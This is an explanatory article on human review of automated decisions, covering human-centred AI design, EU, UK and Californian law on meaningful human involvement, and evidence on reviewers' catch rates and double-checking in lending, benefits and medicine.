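# Human-centred AI at the point of decision: how people review software results, and what they can catch

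## What is human-centred AI, and where does the final review fit in?

Human-centred artificial intelligence (AI) is an approach to designing AI systems around the people who use them and the people they affect, so that the systems support human judgement. It covers the whole life of a system, from choosing what the software should do to handling complaints about it. The final review comes late in that life and is common to lending, medicine, hiring and policing. In this step, a person (the reviewer) examines what the software produces (the output), such as a score, a match, a recommendation or a draft, before it becomes a decision or an action.

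### A design process

The idea of human-centred technology is older than most machine learning in use today. It emerged in the 1980s as a response to the failings of technology-centred thinking, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard on it in 1999. The current version, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2025, defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge from ergonomics.

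The standard describes four activities. A design team first studies the context of use, meaning the users and their goals, tasks, resources and surroundings. It then specifies what the users need, produces a design, and evaluates the design against those needs. If the evaluation reveals a problem, the team returns to the activity where it arose. The process repeats because, according to ISO, many needs emerge only when people react to a proposed solution. For example, a bank designing a review screen for its loan officers would watch them work, write down requirements (such as being able to see the payslip beside the income figure), build a mock-up, and have the officers try it on files with known errors. If the officers missed the errors, the team would change the screen or rethink the requirements.

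ISO counts anyone who uses a system's output as a user, so a loan officer who never touches the model is still a user. The applicant is a stakeholder, and ISO asks designers to take account of stakeholders too. The same standard defines usability as a combination of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. In a final review, an officer who clears forty files an hour on a pleasant screen is efficient and probably satisfied, but may still be ineffective because they catch no errors.

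### The argument about control

One of the principles in ISO (1999) was an appropriate allocation of function between users and technology. The 2019 version no longer lists this as a separate principle, but the main argument in human-centred AI is about how to divide work between people and technology.

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The scale has only one dimension, so more automation on this scale always means less human control.

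In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, put automation and human control on separate axes instead of a single line. He claimed that good design can achieve a high level of both. He had been arguing about control since 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who favoured software agents that take the initiative for their users. He recounts the debate in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

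Shneiderman illustrates this with pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors is more automated, but it gives the patient no control, and the sensors cannot assess perceived pain. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives control with little automation, and needs a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. His preferred design keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose, explains the limits to the patient, and lets a hospital control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

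He does not want high human control and high automation in every case. An airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and people play the piano for the sake of doing it themselves. He also warns against too much of either. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that an interlock would prevent. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that their automatic system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

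The rival view is that more automation must mean less control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues take this view of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little direction. They describe five levels, from a model with no influence on what a program does next to a model that writes and runs new code. Each level moves more control from the person to the system, and they conclude that developers should not build the top level. Their disagreement with Shneiderman is partly about words. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy by how far developers design an agent to work without its user taking part. Under a definition like this, more autonomy necessarily means less user control. Shneiderman's "automation" is closer to the amount of work the machine does, and a machine can do a lot of work while its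 user still makes the important choices.

Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automation, describes a problem that applies however human-centred AI is defined. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) she restates the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. She cites a count of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to interact with it correctly. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation and 45% reported that they had grown more complacent.

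Shneiderman's framework acknowledges this difficulty but does not solve it. He lists loss of skill, and the strain of staying alert when one seldom has to act, among the open questions, and he calls for objective measures of control, which his framework lacks. Until such measures exist, "high control" can mean either that a person is able to intervene or that the person is in a condition to know when to intervene. His most persuasive examples are cameras, lifts and thermostats, where the user sets the goal and soon sees whether the machine has met it. A loan officer, by contrast, did not set the model's goal and may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Endsley's evidence therefore seems to fit final review better, and whether high automation and real control go together needs to be measured case by case.

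Another complaint is that "human-centred" has become too vague to guide anyone. Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023), in *Defining Human-Centered AI*, reviewed 109 publications on the subject and found that about two in three gave no definition. The definitions they did find conflict. Under one, technology should be more like human intelligence, whereas Shneiderman objects even to calling computers teammates. An expert group of the European Commission starts from the unique moral status of human beings, which does little to help a team designing a loan officer's screen. Supporters of the approach make this complaint too. Xu and Gao (2023), in *Enabling Human-Centered AI*, write that the lack of guidance on method makes it hard to adopt, and a review by Bevilacqua et al. (2025) found few practical applications that followed its principles.

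The complaint is justified about the label, but less so about the design methods behind it. Teams that follow ISO's cycle at least have people to observe and things to test. But each team sets its own requirements, so a bank could follow the cycle faithfully and never ask how many errors its officers catch.

### One loan application

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for €12,000 to buy a van, and the bank uses a machine-learning model to assess applications. People have shaped the model's result long before a loan officer sees it.

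Somebody chose the model's goal, which might be to predict whether a borrower will fall three months behind within two years, or how much profit the loan will bring. An applicant who pays late but always pays can look bad on the first measure and good on the second. Somebody also settled the labels, the verdicts on past loans that the model learns from, and had to decide, for example, whether a borrower who missed three payments during a hospital stay and then caught up counts as a default. Analysts chose the features, the facts that the model receives about each applicant. "Months with current employer" is a poor guide to a self-employed electrician, and it takes a person who knows the trade to point this out.

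The bank also gets feedback on the model. Before launch, officers can try it on old files and report, for example, that it treats seasonal income as falling income. After launch, the bank learns from repayments, but only from people it lent to, so repayments can't reveal which applicants it wrongly refused.

If the bank bought the model, people outside the bank made many of these choices. Under EU law, the provider is the body that develops an AI system or has it developed, and the deployer is the body that uses it. Endsley notes that users generally did not develop the system and are even less likely than its developers to understand the limits of its training.

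The electrician's application now reaches final review with a recommendation to refuse. The officer sees in the file that the software has counted an old van loan as outstanding, although he paid it off in March. She approves the new loan against the software's recommendation, which is called an override.

If she had accepted the refusal, only an appeal by the applicant could have reversed it. He would have had to suspect a mistake, find out what it was, and decide that it was worth complaining. By then he might have lost the van and the work that went with it.

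The final review matters so much because it is the bank's last chance to stop an error before it affects someone. Better labels or features would prevent far more errors, since they affect every application, but the officer sees this electrician's file and the people who choose the labels and features never do. If she misses a wrongful refusal, probably no one will notice it later, because it leaves no trace in the repayment records, whereas a wrongful approval may show up as a default. EU law attaches duties to human oversight of some systems partly for such reasons.

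People also need time to review a result. Shneiderman says that in medicine, law and finance there may be time for an alert decision-maker to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or investigate further. When software acts within a fraction of a second, nobody can review the individual action, so safety has to come from design, testing and monitoring.

### Four arrangements

Organisations can place the same officer and the same model in quite different relations to each other.

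In an output-first review, the officer sees the recommendation first, then examines the file and decides. This is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This kind of review is easy to add to an existing process, and the officer can go straight to whatever looks odd. But she no longer comes to the file with an open mind. Endsley writes that people tend to anchor on an AI recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it.

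In a judgement-first review, the officer reads the file and records her own decision before she sees the software's output. She can then revise her decision. The bank gets an independent opinion and a useful signal whenever her first decision differs from the software's output, but she has to read every file in full. The ten-level scale does not cover this arrangement, because its levels describe what the computer does and not when the person decides.

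In a selected-cases review, the software decides the applications that a rule treats as clear and passes the rest to an officer, which is called deferral. Because she doesn't see most files, she can take longer over each case, but no one checks the other files for errors before the decisions reach the applicants.

In the fourth arrangement, the officer has the power to stop a loan. For example, approved loans might pay out at five o'clock unless she blocks them, which corresponds to level 6. If she is busy or distracted and does nothing, the loan goes through, whereas in an output-first review it would be held up. She also needs enough time to use this power. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of high-speed trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before traders can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless.

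Banks and other organisations can combine these, for instance by selecting the doubtful cases and asking for an independent judgement on each. The common phrase "human in the loop" fits nearly all of them, so it conveys little about what the person does. In his essay, Shneiderman also objects that the phrase often implies a grudging acceptance of human control.

### Counting errors

Suppose an officer conducts an output-first review of 100 applications, and an auditor later checks every output against the documents and finds 90 correct and 10 wrong. The electrician's refusal was a wrong output, and the officer caught it. The software also misread a nurse's payslip, added a digit to her income and recommended a loan she could not afford. The officer accepted that recommendation and so missed a wrong output. In a third case, the software rightly recommended a loan to a retired teacher whose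 pension easily covered the payments, but the officer distrusted her short credit history and refused. Overriding a correct output in this way is a false override.

Suppose that the full count comes out like this:

| | Officer accepts the output | Officer overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output correct (90) | 85 correct decisions | 5 false overrides |
| Output wrong (10) | 4 errors missed | 6 errors caught |

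The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The officer also made false overrides in 5 of the 90 correct cases, a little under 6%. The bank therefore made 9 wrong decisions, the 4 she missed and the 5 she introduced, compared with the 10 it would have made without her. A catch rate alone can make a review look much more useful than it is.

All of these figures depend on what counts as "wrong". The example uses the documents in the file as the standard because an auditor can check them. Whether a borrower later repays is a weaker guide to any single case. Out of every 100 borrowers with a true 5% risk of default, about five will default, and the bank may still have been right to lend to all of them.

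Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to overlook what it leaves out. An officer shows it when she accepts the nurse's income on the screen without opening the payslip. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. It would explain the teacher's refusal if the officer habitually trusted her own impression over a model with a better record.

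The table does not show whether either tendency was present. The officer may have missed the nurse's case because she did not look, because she looked but misread the payslip, or because the file had no payslip. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of what she examined and what she knew when she decided.

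## What does the law require of the person who reviews?

The loan officer's work raises two legal questions. The first, under data protection law, is whether she did enough for the bank's decision to count as human. The second, under the EU's AI Act, is whether the software's provider and the bank that deploys it have put her in a position to oversee it. A bank could satisfy one law and breach the other. For example, an officer who studies every file closely is making human decisions, even if nobody has told her that the model handles self-employed applicants badly.

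Both laws place their duties on organisations, so if the reviewer accepts the nurse's inflated income without opening the payslip, the regulator will take it up with the bank.

### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* lists three circumstances in which organisations may take such decisions: entering into a contract, authorisation by law, and the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human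 intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

If a reviewer takes a real part in a decision before it is made, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has no right under that article to demand human intervention afterwards. This gives a bank a reason to put an officer in front of the screen even if she never changes anything. In 2019 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, named the practice "quasi-automation". According to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), he meant using people as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process, and he warned that rules written for purely automated decisions would not cover it.

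The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which any human involvement would exempt a decision. They said that a token review does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the important rulings came later.

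One case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU disagreed (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

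The Court wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would have decided nothing, and the bank generally does not know how the score works.

On this reasoning, the process still counts as automated if the person at the bank nearly always follows the score. The Court did not set a threshold for how often she must follow it. Suppose the electrician's bank had bought its score from a company like SCHUFA. The officer's override would be some evidence that the bank does not draw strongly on the score. Several hundred files without an override would suggest that it does, although an attentive officer with very accurate software could produce the same record.

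Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, that a specialist team investigated them, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found no automated decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part amounted to much more than a purely symbolic act. A company therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers contributed, not just a description of its procedure.

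The Dutch data protection authority had an easier case in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a complete absence of human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber is appealing. It says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026). Because the authority found no involvement at all, its decision gives little guidance on how much would have been enough, and the Court of Appeal's ruling is more useful on that question.

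Hennis also argues that the duty stays with whoever decides about the person, even if another company built the software. A supplier's compliance documents describe the tool, but they cannot show that anyone at the employer looked at a result before acting on it. This seems right but incomplete, because after SCHUFA the supplier may also be making a decision of its own. If a bank buys a score, Article 22 may therefore apply to the supplier as well as the bank.

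Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it. It keeps the word "solely", so the case law on token reviewers would still matter. This proposal is separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act in July 2026. As of May 2026 the EU, unlike the UK, had not loosened its rules, according to the law firm Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

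### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now make most kinds of significant decision by software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for special category data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

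The Act also defines a decision as "solely" automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The parallel rule for police forces, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act, contains the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

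Organisations have to turn to the ICO for what "meaningful" human involvement means. Under its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the rules apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person and no human is meaningfully involved. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the ICO gives "decision" a wide meaning. This matters in hiring, where software may drop a candidate from a longlist well before anyone makes a job offer.

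The reviewer's part has to be active and genuine. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers need a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A recruiter who samples last month's automatic rejections is doing useful quality control, but she was not involved in those rejections. The ICO concluded that many of the employers it looked at were probably relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires, though some may have believed that a human was involved.

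The ICO closed its consultation on the guidance on 29 May 2026 and planned to publish a final version that summer, but in late November Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), dated May, cited evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A statutory code is to follow, probably in 2027, and will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

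Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, wants a firmer rule. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026). The committee thinks that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, and that this view should not simply follow from the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

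A bank would find it hard to meet the committee's standard with output-first review, and could more easily show independence with judgement-first review. The draft guidance, as Chambers summarises it, puts more emphasis on the officer's power to change the outcome, which she can have with either kind of review.

None of this is law yet. The committee recommended that ministers use their existing powers to write the principle into the UK GDPR, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The ICO had told the committee that it did not consider the challenges to privacy and data protection "insurmountable under the current legislation". The government's reply was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

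### What the AI Act requires a reviewer to be able to do

Even when a person clearly makes the decision, they may rely on software they do not understand. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems, which include most software for assessing individuals' creditworthiness and for recruiting staff. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

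Providers can build oversight measures into the product, such as a screen that shows the payslip beside the income figure. They can also, or instead, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as training. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

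The fourth paragraph of the article sets out what the provider must enable these people to do. The right-hand column gives examples of how this applies to the loan officer.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the model learned mostly from salaried borrowers, and notices when refusals of self-employed applicants double in a week |
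| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a confident recommendation may tempt her to skip the payslip |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "30" means a 30% risk of default or a place in a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She approves the electrician's loan, or assesses an unusual file without the software |
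| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She halts a batch of automatic refusals after a faulty import has corrupted the income figures |

Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", so a bank that allowed overrides only for a fixed list of reasons would probably have trouble complying. Point (e) matters a good deal where payments or refusals go out automatically unless someone blocks them, but less where software only gives advice, because nothing happens until the officer acts.

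Point (b) is the most unusual of the five because it writes a psychological tendency into a statute. It requires only that the overseer can remain aware of the tendency. A reviewer can know about a bias and still be swayed by it, so how well reviewers resist it has to be tested in experiments.

Two further limits apply to all five points. They apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue about what a given system needs. And although the provider must enable the overseer to do these things, Article 14 does not require her to check every output or to catch any particular share of the wrong ones.

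The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying a person by their face or another bodily feature, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks.

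The Act requires the two people to verify the result separately, but it does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. The preamble allows one of the two to be the system's operator, and suggests that automatic logging of the two verifications by the system could be enough. In the Amsterdam case, Uber also said that two employees had to agree, but the Court of Appeal was not persuaded that they had done anything of substance.

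The two-person requirement also has an exception for uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The exception covers the public bodies most likely to search for faces, and the people whom a false match would harm most. A shopping centre that runs such a system lawfully could therefore face a stricter rule on checking matches than a police force.

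None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit, hiring and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the duties, and the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks no amendment. Until December 2027, a European bank is responsible for its loan officer under the GDPR but not under Article 14.

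### Corroboration in California

California has taken a different approach to workers whom software flags for discipline or dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), which the law firm CDF Labor Law published before the signing, explains that the law distinguishes between sole and primary reliance on an automated decision system. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and if it relies primarily on one, it may act only after a human review.

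The reviewer has to corroborate the software's output with other information. SmarterArticles, drawing on several law firms' summaries, lists managers' evaluations, personnel records, the worker's own work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

SB 947's corroboration requirement is in one respect stricter than anything in the European rules. An officer who is unsure may override the software under Article 14, but if she does nothing its recommendation can stand, whereas an employer cannot rely on an uncorroborated output under SB 947. Suppose a warehouse system reports that a packer was idle for two hours on Tuesday. If her supervisor finds nothing to confirm the report, he cannot dismiss her based on it, even if he has no reason to think it false.

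How much this protects workers depends on what counts as corroboration. A witness who saw the packer helping a colleague with a jammed conveyor is independent of the software. Six earlier warnings in a personnel file may not be independent if the same system generated them all. SmarterArticles similarly complains that a reviewer may end up checking the software against its own numbers.

The word "primarily" also limits the duty to corroborate. An employer that treats the software as one consideration among several is exempt, and will have good reason to describe its decisions that way. Workers will find it hard to test that claim, because they receive notice only after the event. The bill dropped the advance notice required by an earlier version, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. Workers also cannot sue under the new law. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with penalties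 of up to $500 per violation.

### An ability that the rules assume

All of these rules assume that someone with enough information, authority and time will notice when the software is wrong. Yet none of them requires reviewers to catch a given share of errors, or uses that share to decide whether their involvement counts. A bank could train its officers, give them full authority to override the software, and record that they opened every document. Even if they still missed four errors in ten, their decisions would count as human under the GDPR, and applicants would lose the protections that Article 22 attaches to automated decisions. Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies of this kind, argues that such rules can give people false confidence in flawed systems.

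A related worry is that the reviewer will be blamed for the software's mistakes. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system absorbs responsibility for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The warehouse supervisor could be blamed in this way because he signed the form, even though he did not choose what the software measures or the threshold at which it flags a worker.

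Defenders of these rules can answer that reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. Crick cites Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors, who point out that organisations also put people into automated processes to justify decisions, to be accountable for them, or to slow the process down. A rule that a person must decide has some value even if that person is a mediocre checker, because an identifiable organisation then has to answer for the decision, and the person affected has something to contest.

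The Uber cases support this reply. The drivers who sued could challenge what Uber's employees had done, and Uber lost once the Court of Appeal found its account of this inadequate. The drivers did not have to prove that the fraud software was inaccurate, which would have been nearly impossible from outside the company. Other rights help people build such a case. In a dispute over a refused mobile phone contract (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Article 86 of the AI Act will give many people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, including one that a human made.

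The reply is weaker where the person affected cannot bring a claim, as under SB 947, or does not know there is anything to contest. The Joint Committee found that people are often unaware that AI was used in decisions about them.

Holding the bank responsible to the outside world also leaves the crumple zone in place, because the bank can still blame the officer internally. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law should distinguish between degrees of involvement when assigning responsibility. Someone who only monitors a system, someone who takes one action at the end, and someone who can question the system repeatedly as it works have very different chances of preventing an error. Under this approach, before giving the officer's signature any weight, a court considering the nurse's loan would ask how long the bank had given the officer for the file and whether she could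 open the payslip.

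## How is a review step built?

The design of the review determines whether the loan officer has time to read the payslip, and whether she can open it at all. An article on Mondaq, a legal publisher, warns organisations not to confuse a policy that promises human review with the mechanism that carries it out, or with the records that show it worked. It suggests testing the mechanism by asking, among other things, what triggers a review, who carries it out, what information and practical authority they have, and when they act.

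An invented claim for housing support shows the parts of a review step. A school cook applies in July. Her June payslip includes three months of arrears from a delayed pay rise, and the software treats the total as her normal monthly pay. That figure is above the income limit, so the software recommends refusal, although she is entitled to the support. The claim then goes to a caseworker.

### What the reviewer receives

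If the caseworker's screen shows only "refuse" and a confidence score of 94%, he has nothing to check the recommendation against. With the payslip next to the income figure, he can see the line for arrears. He also needs to know what information the software did not have. The agency asks for three payslips and the cook sent one, but the file will look complete unless the screen shows that two are missing. A note on the software's known limits, such as counting every payment on a payslip as regular pay, shows him what to check.

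Knowing what the software takes into account also helps a reviewer judge when to depart from it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal Management Science, summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand with advice from an algorithm. Participants tended to settle on a fixed compromise between their own figure and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Someone who always averages the two figures will turn the algorithm's forecast of 100 and their own of 140 into 120, even if they have just heard about a large order that the algorithm could not have included. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the habit. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that the software doesn't use employers' letters has good reason to rely on a letter explaining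 the arrears.

Explanations of the software's reasoning are less dependable. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under specific conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided.

The agency has to connect the screen to its document store, update the list of limits whenever the software changes, and pay for the time people spend reading.

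### The choices and what they cost the reviewer

A caseworker who can only accept or reject will struggle with the cook's claim, because the software applied the right rule to the wrong income. It is better to let him correct the figure and rerun the calculation. The journal's *Introduction* reports that Kesavan and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in an American chain of car-parts shops. Letting people adjust the forecasts used by the stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were greatest for products with high margins or little sales history and for those from large suppliers, so an organisation may not want to offer this option everywhere. Letting reviewers change figures also means they can enter wrong ones.

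The caseworker also needs to be able to ask the cook for the missing payslips so that he does not have to guess, although she may then wait another week. He should also be able to escalate the claim to a specialist if it raises a question beyond his training, such as how to treat income from a family trust. Specialists are scarce, though, and a caseworker with a long queue may escalate claims just to get rid of them.

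The effort each option takes matters as much as which options are available. Suppose accepting takes one click, while rejecting takes a form and a supervisor's signature. A caseworker who thinks the software is probably wrong may still accept, because he is not sure enough to spend a quarter of an hour on rejecting it. This can happen even if he is neither lazy nor biased, and teaching him about automation bias would not reduce the work that rejecting takes.

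The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has this kind of imbalance. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have less time to change their decision after accepting a recommendation than after rejecting one. The group fears that targets and backlogs will lead officials to rubber-stamp the results. In August 2025, it complained to the data protection regulator about the Home Office's tools.

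The Home Office describes a more limited role for the tool. In a decision notice published by the ICO, it says that business rules include or exclude certain conditions to recommend which immigration action staff could consider next, so they don't have to search for the next suitable record. If so, an official who accepts a recommendation still has to consider the case. Privacy International has shown that the design favours acceptance, but it does not report how often officials accept recommendations or how often they are wrong to do so.

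The agency could ask the caseworker for one line of reasons whether he accepts the output or overrides it, naming the document that settled the matter, such as "June payslip, arrears excluded". There are reasonable grounds for requiring reasons only for overrides, since written reasons discourage overrides based on a hunch or a prejudice and point developers to possible faults. But then nobody learns why the caseworker accepted the other outputs, and he learns that accepting is quicker. Writing a line for every claim takes perhaps half a minute each time. Reviewers may start pasting the same line into every file, so somebody has to read a sample.

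### Two signatures and one check

Some organisations ask a second person to confirm the decision, as the EU's two-person rule requires for biometric matches. How much this helps depends on whether the second person works independently.

Suppose each of two caseworkers catches 60% of wrong outputs. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and together they will catch 84%. If the second caseworker always agrees with the first, they will still miss 40%. If the second checks one in four of the outputs that the first accepted and accepts the rest unchecked, they will miss 34%, so paying a second caseworker reduces misses by only six percentage points. Even 84% is optimistic, because two people with the same training and the same incomplete file will tend to miss the same errors.

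The best evidence on how seeing the first verdict affects the second reviewer comes from breast cancer screening. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared results for 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the verdict was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, hiding the verdict made almost no difference.

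When a second reader agrees with a recall, the woman usually gets no third opinion, because only disagreements have to go to arbitration. It is less clear how hiding the first reader's verdict affects the final results. Centres that hid it found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.86% at centres that showed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer where the verdict was hidden and 20.6% where it was visible. Nobody assigned the centres to a method, so they may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid their verdicts, even though the second reader's later decision could not have influenced them.

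These readers were checking each other rather than software, but a caseworker confirming a colleague's decision is in much the same position. On hospital wards, two nurses often have to sign for a medicine, but the second may not check it independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour had influenced the second nurse's check, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

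Nurses have practical reasons for working this way. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found too few people and too little time for independent checks. Some nurses also thought the checks were pointless for familiar medicines. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A second signature can mean different things to different people. At one of the 16 English hospital trusts in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, the signature was meant under the policy to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought they were confirming only the contents of the bag or syringe. In the simulation study *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

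A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared had not defined or measured independence, so this evidence does not prove that independent checks are useless.

When the second person does work independently, they can find much that the first missed, but they can also raise many false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers' recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see the first verdicts, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The second reading therefore increased the number of cancers found by about 13%.

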